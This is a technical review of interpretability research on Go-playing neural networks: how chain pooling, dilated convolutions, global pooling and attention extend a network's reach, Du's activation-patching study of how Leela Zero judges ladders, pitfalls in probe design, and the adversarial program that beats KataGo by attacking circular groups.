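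*Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, a post about a 2014 paper on move prediction, quotes the paper's remark that its network sometimes behaved as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive or dead.

### An eye too far away

Wu trained the networks to predict the next move in games between strong human players. Each network starts with a 5×5 convolution, and its residual blocks typically have 192 channels. The networks played well for their size. Without any search, a 12-block network won all 500 of its games against GNU Go, an older program that doesn't use a neural network.

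In the distance test, a group has an eye at its lower end and room to make another at the top edge of the board. The opponent turns the lower eye into a false one, so the group has to make the upper eye immediately. The network suggested the right move when the two places were close together, but stopped doing so when Wu moved the lower eye far enough down the chain, even though the move was just as necessary.

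Wu attributes the failure to the network having too few layers to carry information that far. In a five-block network of this design, the first layer gives a reach of 2 points, the blocks add 10, and two convolutions in the policy head add 3. Except through global pooling, the probability of a move can therefore depend only on stones up to 15 points away. Wu didn't measure the exact distance at which the network stopped finding the correct move, so the test can't show whether it used its full reach or failed at a shorter distance.

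Some evidence suggests that networks can fail well within their reach. In 2016 another programmer trained a small network to predict the final owner of every point. In one position it predicted with high confidence that the top stones of a black chain would survive, but its predictions for stones of the same chain two or three lines below were uncertain. All stones in a chain share the same fate, yet the network's output was closer to a separate guess for each stone. Its six 5×5 convolutions gave it a reach of 12, enough to cover the whole area.

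### Pooling along a chain

That programmer proposed a remedy called chain pooling, which Wu later built and tested. It adds a block to the network that works as follows:

1. A 3×3 convolution computes a small number of channels, 32 in Wu's first version.
2. Ordinary code sorts the stones on the board into chains.
3. For each chain $C$ and channel $k$, the block finds the largest value at any of the chain's stones, $m_k(C) = \max_{p \in C} z_k(p)$.
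4. It writes $m_k(C)$ at every stone of the chain, and zero at every empty point.
5. A second 3×3 convolution processes the result, and the block adds it to its input.

If one channel responds to a damaged eye, a high value in that channel at the bottom of a chain reaches the top in one step, however long the chain is.

With this block, the network suggested the second eye at any distance when solid lines of stones connected the group, and to some extent even when the chain had a gap. It also found better moves in large capturing races, and in endgame positions where filling a neutral point next to a long chain required a defensive move far away. This suggests that the original network could recognise the damaged eye and the reply, and mainly lacked a way to connect the two. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wu trained the new network separately and it may have learned different features.

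The result also does not show that the network counted eyes, because a maximum is the same whether a chain has one eye or two. The pooled channel might have carried a simpler signal, such as whether the opponent had just attacked one of the chain's eyes. Wu's published code gives the network the locations of the last five moves, so that signal would have been easy to compute.

Chain pooling did little for the network's overall play. The new network won 292 of 600 games (49%) against the old one, consistent with equal strength. It was slightly worse at predicting human moves. Wu measured this with the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the move actually played. The best 12-block network had a loss of about 1.35 on one collection of games, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely moves. Chain pooling raised the loss by 0.010, and the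 gap remained after 64 million training steps. A version with two 64-channel blocks lowered the loss, but only by about 0.005 early in training.

Wu suggested that the positions the new block fixed might be rare or unimportant, or that the block might make the rest of the network fit less well. Either way, overall strength is a poor measure of whether a network can judge a long chain, because a network could have a serious blind spot and still play almost as well in ordinary games.

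Chain pooling was also slow. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, found that it roughly doubled his network's running time and said he would rather have twice as many layers. However, he reported that even a network with 20 layers, enough to span the board, had difficulty with very long chains. Álvaro, another developer on the same mailing list, had asked for a new operation for chain pooling in the TensorFlow software library, but he also concluded that it was too slow to be useful.

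Chain pooling is also limited because it follows chains rather than groups. Wu pointed out in that exchange that it wouldn't help a large group made of many small chains joined by diagonal or other loose connections.

### Dilated convolutions

Wu found a remedy that takes less computation: dilated convolutions, which sample the same number of points as ordinary ones but space them further apart. In the formula for a convolution, $x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$ becomes $x_c(i+du,\,j+dv)$. With $d=3$, for example, the layer combines the values at a point with those three lines away in each direction and skips the points between.

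In every block after the first, Wu replaced 64 of the 192 channels in the first convolution with dilated ones, using $d=2$ or $d=3$. This extends the reach of a five-block network by between 4 and 8 points. Wu then compared five-block networks with and without the change on three positions:

- The opponent sacrifices a stone to make one eye false, and the group needs another eye in the upper right.
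- The opponent attacks an eye from inside, and the group needs another at the top.
- The opponent fills a distant liberty in a capturing race, and the group needs an immediate answer.

The ordinary network missed the reply in all three positions, but the dilated network found it. Wu guesses that early layers compute which stones two or three points apart are connected, and the dilated convolutions then pass information about eyes and liberties along these links. If so, the network could follow a loosely connected group as well as a solid chain.

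The eye positions are better evidence of how far a network can see than the capturing race is. In Wu's published code, the input marks every stone of a chain that has one, two or three liberties. If a chain has few enough liberties, filling a distant one can change the input right next to the correct reply. The input doesn't mark eyes, so information about a broken eye has to travel through the layers. Coulom said that supplying liberty counts solved only a small part of the problem.

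Dilated convolutions didn't noticeably improve or worsen average move prediction. Wu took this as a sign that the network was giving up some accuracy in local fights for better long-range judgement. When Wu later tested 14-block networks trained on games by Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the dilated version was about 20 to 25 Elo points stronger. That gain is too small to be sure of, because two networks that Wu trained in exactly the same way had differed by 34 points. Ordinary convolutions were also already enough for these larger networks to span the board.

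### Global pooling and the territory map

Global pooling, which KataGo later adopted, improved Wu's networks far more than chain pooling or dilation. In the first version, a 3×3 convolution parallel to the main path of the policy head computes 16 channels. The network takes the maximum, mean and standard deviation of each channel over the whole board, which gives 48 numbers. It multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights and adds the results to the policy head's channels, using the same values at every point. Wu later dropped the standard deviation because it didn't help.

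Wu looked at the 16 channels on various positions and could interpret most of them:

| Wu's interpretation | Channels | Where they were active |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the game | 4 | Near stones, away from settled groups, or along unfinished borders |
| Recent moves | 5 | Near one of the last two moves, in five different ways |
| Ko | 1 | On any ko fight worth winning |
| Urgency or weakness | 4 | Near weak groups, or where stones were fighting in contact |
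| Who is ahead | 2 | In areas that one player controlled, with one channel for each player |

The ko channel has the best supporting evidence. After a player captured in an important ko, the network began to suggest threats all over the board, including some too far away for ordinary convolutions to connect to the ko. It didn't suggest these moves when there was no ko. Information about the ko must have passed through the pooled channels, since only pooling could carry it that far.

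In a later network of the same kind, Wu found a channel that formed a rough map of territory. In the published example, it marked a white group in the upper right as dead. Wu had trained this network only to predict moves, never on who won or who owned each point at the end. It could still learn something about dead groups from human games, because strong players rarely play moves to rescue them or to capture them unnecessarily.

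The picture shows that such a channel exists and was right about at least one group, but not how often it is right. The channel might simply compare the number of black and white stones nearby, which would mark many dead groups correctly because dead groups usually have enemy stones all around them. A matched pair of positions that differ by one stone could distinguish the two explanations. If the extra stone gives the surrounded group a second eye, a channel that tracks life and death should change over the whole group, while one that compares numbers of stones should hardly change.

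It is also unclear how the network uses this information. Pooling discards the dead group's location, but the channel's average would help to estimate who is ahead. Wu thought the network used that estimate to choose between safe and risky moves. Testing whether it also uses the group's status to choose moves nearby would take a separate experiment, such as altering the channel at those stones and checking whether the move probabilities change.

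The network may have represented liberties and eyes even though the list includes no channel for either. Wu inspected only the channels that fed into the pooling step, and a network could represent an eye in a combination of several other channels.

### Ladders: what a network can compute and what it learns

The failures with distant eyes could come from the architecture or the training. Wu's ladder experiments separate these causes much better. Wu first trained a network to mark every chain that was in an inescapable atari or that the opponent could put into one. With 3 or 4 residual blocks, the network solved ladders extending about 10 points, close to the furthest its convolutions could reach. Its confidence fell near that limit, sometimes from over 95% to 70% for a working ladder, particularly when the stone that might stop the ladder stood near the edge of the ladder's path.

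Wu then built a block for longer ladders. It shifts each row of the board one place further than the row above, so that diagonals become columns, computes running averages along these columns, and shifts the board back. It does this for all four diagonal directions. The network sets the weights in the averages, so it can give most weight to the first stone that a ladder would meet. After training on the ladder task, a network with this block judged ladders that extended far beyond the reach of its ordinary convolutions.

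When Wu put the same block into a network that learned only to predict human moves, the network didn't learn to read ladders, although the architecture was able to solve long ones. The network did use the block for something, since the loss fell by about 0.015 early in training and by slightly more than 0.010 later on, but Wu couldn't tell what.

This is probably because strong players read a ladder before they start it, so they seldom start one that fails or run from one that works. The network can therefore usually predict the next move without reading out the ladder. Wu expected networks to learn ladders better from self-play, because a program that misreads ladders will play them out and lose. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives this some support, as it found that Leela Zero had learned to judge simple ladders without any ladder input.

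Wu also tried training a network of 4 or 5 blocks on move prediction and ladders at once. When the ladder task had a small weight, the network learned to recognise local captures, including ones along the edge, but not long ladders. It learned long ladders properly only when Wu gave the ladder task so much weight that move prediction got worse. A small network may therefore have enough capacity to learn a concept but use that capacity for things that help more often.

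Finally, Wu computed the ladders in ordinary code and gave the network the answers as input. The network then handled most ladders well, but it still sometimes ran from a ladder that the input marked as working, or failed to capture stones in one. Wu attributed these mistakes to the lack of such positions in human games. A probe could therefore read a ladder's status perfectly from the input even when the network chooses the wrong move.

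### Attention in a ten-block network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks, both of which could carry information across the whole board. One had only residual blocks, while the other, ResTNet, replaced three of them with Transformer blocks, which use attention. In an attention layer, each point takes a weighted average of information from all 361 points, and the network computes the weights from the position. Information can cross the board in one step, as in global pooling, but unlike in global pooling, each point can draw on different stones.

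The residual network and ResTNet both learned from a million games by strong amateurs. Ju and colleagues then froze them and trained an extra output on about 1.66 million ladders to predict whether the defender would escape. This is in effect a probe, though only of the end of the tower, and such work on Go networks has otherwise been lacking since 2022. On 166,500 test ladders, evenly split between escapes and captures, the predictions were right 59% of the time for the residual network and 80% for ResTNet.

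The residual network's low score fits Wu's finding that predicting human moves doesn't teach long ladders, even when a network has enough reach. The probe's output was meant to be 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture, and Ju and colleagues counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. Some of the errors may therefore be outputs that had the right sign but were too close to zero, so the score can't be read simply as nine points above guessing. The study also didn't test networks with random weights, so part of ResTNet's advantage could come from attention making distant stones easier for the probe to use, whether or not training had taught the network about ladders.

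Ju and colleagues also tested life-and-death status directly, on 24 games in which an adversarial program had led KataGo to lose a circular group. They added an output that predicts each point's final owner, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The squared error is therefore 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 for a completely confident wrong one. The average error was 2.58 for the residual network and 1.07 for ResTNet. In 11 of the 24 games, the residual network's error was above 3.6, meaning that it predicted the wrong owner for the stones with near-total confidence.

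The adversary then played 30 games from each of 24 openings with circular groups. On average, its attack succeeded in 70% of games against the residual network and 24% against ResTNet, which had also judged these groups better.

For the residual network alone, the link is much weaker. The correlation between its error in a game and how often it lost from the matching opening is only about 0.24, assuming the games and openings are numbered in the same order, as they seem to be. In three games its error was below 0.01, yet the attack succeeded from the matching openings 80%, 67% and 93% of the time. One reason may be that Ju and colleagues measured the errors near the end of the game, when the group's fate was settled, whereas a network has to recognise the danger many moves earlier to save the group.

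Unlike chain pooling, attention also improved general play. With equal thinking time, ResTNet won 61% of its games against four KataGo networks, while the residual network won 54%. The order of the blocks also affected playing strength. On a 9×9 board, a six-block network with Transformers as its third and last blocks won 61% of its games, but moving the first Transformer block to the start lowered this to 44%. Ju and colleagues conclude that a network needs to extract local patterns before it combines information from across the board.

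They also published maps of the attention weights. In one example, the weights from a single point fall only on white stones that survive to the end of the game, even though these are scattered over the board. The example is striking, but like Wu's territory map, it shows one position, chosen from many possible points and attention maps, and has no error rate.

### Local shapes in KataGo's evaluation

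Zhou and colleagues' stone-removal method gives some evidence about local shapes in KataGo's evaluation. After they corrected for KataGo's bias on boards where one side has many more stones, more than 90% of the effects were small, though this is partly because the method favours descriptions with few large effects.

Three-stone patterns from one position also appeared in another, while an eight-stone pattern did not. This is some evidence that KataGo's evaluation reuses small shapes. The shapes may not be local, though, because the method doesn't limit how far apart the stones can be.

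A single position still had roughly 100 to 250 important combinations, too many for a person to study one by one. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for smaller sets of stones that kept recurring within them, and gave each set $T$ a score:

$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\big].$$

$I_{\text{and}}(S)$ is the combined effect of $S$, and $I_{\text{or}}(S)$ is its any-one-stone effect. A set of three stones gets three fifths of the effect of a five-stone combination that contains it. Positive scores favour White.

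Zhou and colleagues marked 50 such sets with guidance from professional players. In one position, adding a white stone to a white shape lowered the score, and the players agreed that the extra stone was a wasted move. In another, a set containing a white stone that protected four others scored higher than the same set with a less useful stone in its place. Both results match human ideas about efficient shape and protection.

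The results were harder to interpret when stones were effectively captured but still on the board. In one position, the players considered two black stones caught and White ahead, but couldn't explain the scores of the sets that included those stones. This may be due to the method rather than a misjudgment by KataGo. The method computes each score from boards with stones removed, and on many of those boards the white stones around the two black ones are gone, so the capture would fail.

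## How Leela Zero judges ladders

Ladders are among the first tactics that beginners learn, but networks trained by self-play take a long time to learn them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reported that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders much later in training than expected. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) tested its program on 100 ladder positions throughout training. The program's skill rose and fell, and it still made mistakes late in training, even with a search of 6,400 steps per move. The researchers suspected that convolutional networks memorise particular ladder situations because their architecture doesn't suit a general method.

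Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero judges ladders, and seems to be the fullest causal account of how a Go network handles any capturing tactic. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo, although KataGo is probably quite a bit stronger, because KataGo's input already marks the moves that capture in a ladder, while Leela Zero has to compute ladders itself.

Du studied Leela Zero's network without the tree search. The network has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. Its policy learns from searches of up to 1,600 steps per move, so Du wanted to know whether the network had learned to carry out some kind of search internally.

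### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 matched pairs of boards. On every board, Black has started a ladder against White and it is Black's turn. Only one board in each pair has a ladder breaker, a white stone on the ladder's future path that would let White escape. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary from pair to pair.

For each board, Du recorded the log of the probability that the policy gave to continuing the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The breaker, a single white stone, therefore makes the network about twelve times less likely to continue. Because Du averaged the logs, both percentages are geometric means, and the ordinary averages would be at least as high.

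The extra white stone in each pair might lower the ladder move's probability by giving Black something else worth doing, such as attacking that stone, even if the network had learned nothing about ladders. A third board in each set, with the white stone a few lines away from the ladder's path, would have measured this effect, but Du doesn't report such a control.

### Activation patching, step by step

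To find out which parts of the network cause the drop, Du used activation patching:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite the activations of certain channels in certain layers with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the log probability of the ladder move.

If the overwritten channels carry the information about the breaker, the network should now treat the ladder as broken, although there is no breaker on the board. Write $L_{\text{nb}}$ for the log probability without a breaker, $L_{\text{b}}$ for the log probability with one, and $L_{\text{patched}}$ for the result of the patch. The effect of the patch is

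$$E = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{nb}}}{L_{\text{b}} - L_{\text{nb}}}.$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the whole drop scores 100%. Suppose a patch lowers the log probability from −0.925 to −2.883. Then

$$E = \frac{-2.883 + 0.925}{-3.375 + 0.925} = \frac{-1.958}{-2.450} \approx 79.9\%,$$

which is the score of Du's most important patch. In terms of probability, the ladder move falls from 39.7% to 5.6%.

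Because the scores are on a log scale, small scores can correspond to noticeable changes in move probabilities. For example, a patch with an effect of 15.7% lowers the move's probability from 39.7% to 27%, which is about a third of the total drop in probability.

Scores also needn't add up to 100%. One reader of the post pointed out that some patches could have negative effects, in which case the positive ones would sum to more than 100%. A patch that scored 100% might still not contain everything relevant, since the network could store the same information in two places. Du describes patches in one direction only, from the board with the breaker to the board without it. These show that a channel is enough to make the network less likely to play a working ladder, but not that removing the channel's signal would make it play a broken one.

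### One channel in the first five blocks

Du first patched each of the 256 channels across the layers. Thirteen channels had an effect below 0.1%, and another 91 had one between 0.1% and 1%. Du took this as a sign that much of the network plays no part in judging ladders. But the other 152 channels, more than half, had effects of 1% or more, so the computation is not confined to a few channels.

Du then used path patching, which changes the signal along only one route, such as the one from block 12 straight to the policy head through the skip connections. Ordinary patching, by contrast, changes everything that happens after the patched layer.

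This is simplest in a network where each block adds its result $f(x)$ to its input $x$. Leela Zero also applies a rectifier after the addition, so Du redefined the contribution of each block to include the rectifier's effect:

$$\tilde f(x) = \max\big(0,\; x + f(x)\big) - x.$$

The block then outputs $x + \tilde f(x)$, and the activations at the top of the tower are a sum of contributions from all the blocks. Where the rectifier changes nothing, $\tilde f$ equals $f$.

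Blocks before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move. Most of the middle layers contributed a little, and the direct effect grew toward the end of the tower. Some late layers reduced the network's confidence in a working ladder, which Du thought might be a way of avoiding overconfidence.

The results were very different when Du measured the total effect, including effects that pass through later layers. The first five or so layers had a very large total effect, apparently because they compute features that many later layers use.

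Most of this early effect passes through a single channel. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4, the first five blocks, had an effect of 79.9%. The next largest effect in those layers was 15.7%, from channel 244. The patch to channel 118 replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, about one in every 2,000 output by the tower's blocks.

To learn how the network produces this signal, Du also searched for the important inputs to channel 118 and found 154 combinations of layer and channel: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they had an effect of only 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of channel 118. The rest must come from inputs that the search left out. The network therefore gathers the signal from many channels, concentrates it in one, and then spreads it out again.

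| Patch | Effect | Approximate probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | 27% |
| 154 inputs to channel 118 | 31.5% | 18% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 3.4% |

The probabilities in the middle three rows come from putting Du's scores and average log probabilities into the formula.

### How early the signal appears

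In Du's example, the breaker is so far away that information about it needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 looks very different on the two boards. Du concludes that the network works out whether the ladder is good about as soon as its convolutions allow. This agrees with Wu's finding that networks of three or four blocks can solve ladders about 10 points long if trained directly on that task.

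The patching score doesn't quite establish this. The patch replaces channel 118 at all 361 points, including those near the breaker. If the channel held a signal only around the breaker at layer 4, later blocks could still carry it to the ladder, and the score might be just as high. The picture of the channel is better evidence about timing, but it shows only one example. Patching only the points around the ladder move would settle the question, as would comparing scores for breakers at different distances. Five blocks can carry a signal at most 11 points, so a signal from a breaker 14 points away can't have reached the ladder by layer 4.

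The early signal also bears on whether the network searches internally. Du found a few channels that, when plotted, seemed to show the ladder being played out across the board. A probe might well have recovered the ladder's future path from these channels, but they were not causally relevant to the network's choice of move. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics. By contrast, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching to argue that a chess network does look ahead.

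A rough count supports Du's conclusion. Each diagonal step of a ladder takes two moves by each player, so a ladder eight steps from the breaker takes about 32 moves to play out. The first four blocks and the layer before them have only nine convolutions, so the network would have to simulate three or four moves per convolution. Checking for a white stone along the diagonal is much quicker, since the network only has to pass a signal along a straight line.

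Such a shortcut would fail in some positions. For example, the ladder may still work if Black has a stone on the path in front of White's. Du's dataset has only single breakers, so it can't show whether channel 118 also depends on black stones. Adding one black stone to some of the boards would be an easy test.

### Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders

To test whether channel 118 is the network's ladder concept, as the earlier results suggest, Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer had a ladder. The policy changed completely, as it should, but channel 118 looked almost the same.

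The channel therefore carries a narrower signal, something like "a white stone blocks this diagonal", whether or not a ladder will run along it. Later layers must combine this signal with others that show whether Black has a ladder to play. Du didn't find out how the network recognises the start of a ladder. The comparison is by eye and covers one example, but the result is clear enough to rule out the simplest interpretation.

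A researcher might train a probe on Du's 50 pairs to tell working ladders from broken ones. If channel 118 responded perfectly to breakers, the probe could reach an AUC of 1 using that channel alone, and the researcher might wrongly report that Leela Zero represents working ladders by layer 4. The researcher would only discover the mistake by testing the probe on boards without ladders.

A better test set would have equal numbers of four kinds of board, with and without a ladder and with and without a stone in the breaker's position. Only boards with a ladder and no breaker would count as positive examples. The same probe would score them above the two kinds of board with a breaker, but it would give the same score to boards with neither a ladder nor a breaker. Its AUC would be

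$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac56 \approx 0.83.$$

Even this would look respectable if the researcher reported only the total score, but separate scores for the four kinds of board would show where the probe fails.

Even a perfect score on all four kinds wouldn't show that the network has combined the ladder and breaker signals by that layer. Suppose a layer holds a number $s$ that is 1 when there is a ladder and a number $t$ that is 1 when there is a breaker. Then $s - t$ is 1 for a working ladder and 0 or less for everything else. A linear probe could learn this subtraction itself, even if the network didn't combine the two signals until twenty blocks later. To find the layer where the network combines them, a researcher would have to patch the activations and see what happens to the move.

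The same problem could arise with life and death. A network might have one signal for a damaged eye and another for a surrounded group, and a linear probe could add them to predict that the group is dead. The probe would be accurate wherever the two signals were enough to decide the group's status. It could also be accurate in positions where the network itself fails to combine them and plays the wrong move.

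### One direction and two starting lengths

The results for channel 118 apply only to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Go is the same game if you rotate or reflect the board, but a convolutional network doesn't have this symmetry built in and has to learn each direction separately. Leela Zero judges ladders about equally well in all four directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du on this part of the project, found that each of the other three directions seems to have its own breaker channel, which is also early in the network and has a large effect. The post doesn't give scores for these channels.

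A probe trained on ladders in one direction could therefore fail completely on the others, even though the network handles them all equally well. The obvious precaution is to train the probe on all rotations and reflections of each position and report its score for each direction separately. The same precaution makes sense for atari and eyes, since the network may have learned separate detectors for, say, a chain whose last liberty is above it and one whose last liberty is to its right.

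Du also used only two starting lengths for the ladders, because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ones much worse. Longer ladders were harder even though more of the ladder was already on the board. Du attributes this to the fact that players almost never play ladders out in real games, so few long ones appeared in the network's training data. This fits the suspicion of Tian and colleagues that networks learn particular situations, since a general method for reading ladders shouldn't depend on how many stones are already in place.

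These failures would have been a good test of whether a readable signal predicts mistakes, but Du doesn't report whether channel 118 still responds correctly to breakers on the boards with unusual lengths. If it does, the fault would lie in a later step, such as recognising the ladder, and someone monitoring only channel 118 would miss it. If it doesn't, the channel's output could serve as a warning.

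Earlier versions of Leela Zero couldn't read ladders at all, and Du suggested looking for the point in training when the ability appeared. If channel 118 began responding to ladder breakers at about the same time, this would also strengthen the case that the network's skill depends on that channel.

### Where Leela Zero stores information

Du also studied how the network arranges information in general, which is useful to know when designing probes. Du first passed the activations after each block straight to the final policy head, skipping the remaining blocks. Language model researchers call this method the logit lens. The shape of the position was recognisable even after the first block. In Du's two example positions, the eventual best moves stood out by about layer 10, but the output didn't closely resemble the final policy until after layer 30.

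This only works if the early blocks store information in roughly the format that the policy head takes as input. Du concluded that information mostly stays at the same point and in the same channel from block to block. Some channels encode each player's stones throughout the tower. Channel 166 resembles the final policy, and even after the first block it is active only at empty points.

That supports the assumption behind per-point probes, that the activations at a stone contain the information about that stone. It also means a probe trained on one layer may work on the next few without retraining. But Du found that the network sometimes clears a channel partway through and reuses it for something else, so a probe that works at layer 5 could give meaningless results at layer 25.

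Du measured how much the probability distribution from each layer differed from the final policy, averaged over 50 boards from real games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a paper on chess networks, describes Du's use of the logit lens as limited to such overall measures. An average over all moves can't show, for example, whether the middle layers favor the right reply to a ladder and later layers favor a different move.

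Some channels store information about each point one row below it. For example, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by a row. The reason seems to be that the shift frees the top row to store the network's estimate of how good it would be to pass, which doesn't belong to any point on the board.

Du traced this through the weights of the policy head. The head first reduces the 256 channels to two maps of the board. Both resemble the policy, but one is shifted down. The next layer mostly copies these maps to the output, moving the shifted one back into place. It computes the score for passing mainly from the top row of the shifted map.

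A probe that reads only the activations at a stone will misread the shifted channels, because their values there describe the point above. This could easily make the result less clear for a concept like atari, which depends on the stone's neighbours. Also giving the probe the activations at the neighbouring points would avoid the problem, but the probe would then have nine times as many weights and more opportunity to compute the concept on its own.

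The weights also show that the third row from the bottom of the unshifted map contributes to the score for passing, so the network should be more likely to pass when the best moves lie on that row. Du built such a position and rotated it to make four equivalent boards. The policy for ordinary moves looked essentially the same on all four, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability on the first board as on the others.

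This quirk is small, but it is a rare case where someone found a flaw in a Go network by examining its weights and then confirmed it in the network's output. It also shows that activations at the edge can contain information about the whole board. If a probe for group status did unusually well on edge stones, it might be using this information rather than information about the group itself.

Leela Zero stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard patterns. The value head combines the 256 channels into a single map of the board. It treats one set of alternating points as evidence that the player to move is winning, and another set, offset by one column, as evidence that the player is losing. Du couldn't explain the pattern. In other convolutional networks, checkerboards usually come from layers that skip or pool points, but Leela Zero has no such layers.

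For a whole-board concept, a probe that first averages each channel over the board could miss this information, because the average mixes intersections with opposite meanings. For a concept that belongs to a group, a probe could instead use the information as a shortcut. The owner of a large dead group usually loses the game, so a probe trained to recognise dead groups could score well by reading the checkerboard at the group's stones. It would then repeat the value head's mistakes about the group instead of revealing them. Matched pairs could rule this out if the experimenter added points elsewhere on the board to keep the winner the same.

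### Escaping atari

Ladders suit this kind of analysis because a simple breaker always lies along a predictable diagonal. Two other project participants, Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh, began studying how Leela Zero escapes from atari, which is much closer to counting liberties. Du proposed focusing on chains that would gain two liberties by extending, from one to three, since going from one to two is essentially the start of a ladder. The post describes this work as preliminary and gives no results.

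The task is harder because a chain can have any shape, so the network can't find its liberties by checking in a fixed direction. Du thought understanding how the network finds liberties might help explain why networks miscount those of very large groups.

Du's method would need few changes for this task. In each pair of boards, a chain would be in atari on one board and have a second liberty on the other, and patching would show which channels lead the network to extend. The experimenter could then lengthen the chain and move the second liberty further away. If the network follows chains stone by stone, those channels should respond in later layers as the path along the chain gets longer, even when the straight-line distance stays the same. If it relies on local shapes, they should stop responding correctly once the liberty is too far away.

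## Why Go networks misjudge large and circular groups

Well before anyone studied the problem, players noticed that Go programs could miscount the liberties of very large groups. Users of Leela Zero collected positions where its network failed to detect that a large chain was in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari. An intermediate player would have seen the danger easily. Wu observed that networks had no trouble with small groups and made mistakes mainly on large, sprawling ones, often shaped like a sea urchin.

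Wu took this as a sign that the networks hadn't learned a correct general method of counting. They seemed to have learned rules of thumb that almost always work, and the exceptions come up too rarely for training to correct them. When Wu gave a network liberty counts as input, these blind spots seemed to go away entirely. This was Wu's impression, not a measured error rate, but it suggested that the problem was counting and that it had a simple fix.

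KataGo receives those counts as input. It still turned out to have a much worse blind spot for certain large groups.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary, whose network has only six residual blocks, learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick and started again, the new adversary learned to attack circular groups, a weakness the researchers hadn't known about. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

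One of its games shows how the attack works. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. From move 20, the adversary built a small group that any player would normally consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then enclosed the ring from outside over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until the adversary's move 189, and someone who had played Go for a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

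The adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's predicted chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

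The adversary is otherwise a weak player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Search helps KataGo only if it reaches the capture, because KataGo evaluates every earlier position with the same mistaken network. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

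Those games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against shallow searches. The final version set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

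### Large groups without a ring

Before the adversary turned to circular groups, it attacked large groups that usually weren't circular. About 40% of the way through its training, this attack was consistently beating KataGo's network when the network played without search. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded it with ko fights and single stones in atari. KataGo often made the fatal mistake itself, by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of the group connected.

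So the network still misjudged some large groups even when given liberty counts. One possible reason is that the input shows each chain's liberties before the next move, so when a move joins two chains, the network still has to compute how many liberties the combined chain will have.

Search corrected these mistakes much more easily, though. At 4,096 visits, KataGo almost never lost to this early attack. The adversary became dangerous to KataGo with search only after switching to circular groups and learning to set longer traps.

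### Counting around a ring

Wu suggested an explanation for the trouble with rings. A convolutional network works like the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one person to the next. Each layer can move information only to neighbouring points, so a count of a long chain's liberties has to build up over many layers. A network could do this in a simple way:

1. At each stone, it counts the liberties next to that stone.
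2. It adds the count arriving from one side and passes the sum on to the other side, with a separate count for each direction.
3. Where the chain branches, it adds up the counts from the other branches before passing them on.
4. To get the chain's total at any stone, it adds that stone's own liberties to the counts arriving from all directions.

Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the east and one from the west. The network passes four to the west and two to the east, and the total for the chain is five.

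Counting liberties by passing messages from stone to stone works on a straight or branching chain, except for liberties that touch more than one of its stones, because each liberty has only one route to any given stone. Every message stops when it reaches the end of a branch. A ring has no end, so a count can travel around it and include the same liberties again.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Take a ring of $n$ stones, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. If a message moves one stone clockwise at each step, the count it has gathered on reaching stone $i$ after $t$ steps is

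$$m_t(i) = \ell_i + \ell_{i-1} + \dots + \ell_{i-t+1},$$

where the numbering wraps around the ring. A six-by-six square outline has 20 stones. Suppose it has three liberties in all. A network with 40 residual blocks has about 80 convolutions, enough for four full circuits, so the count could reach $4 \times 3 = 12$. A group that is close to capture would look very safe.

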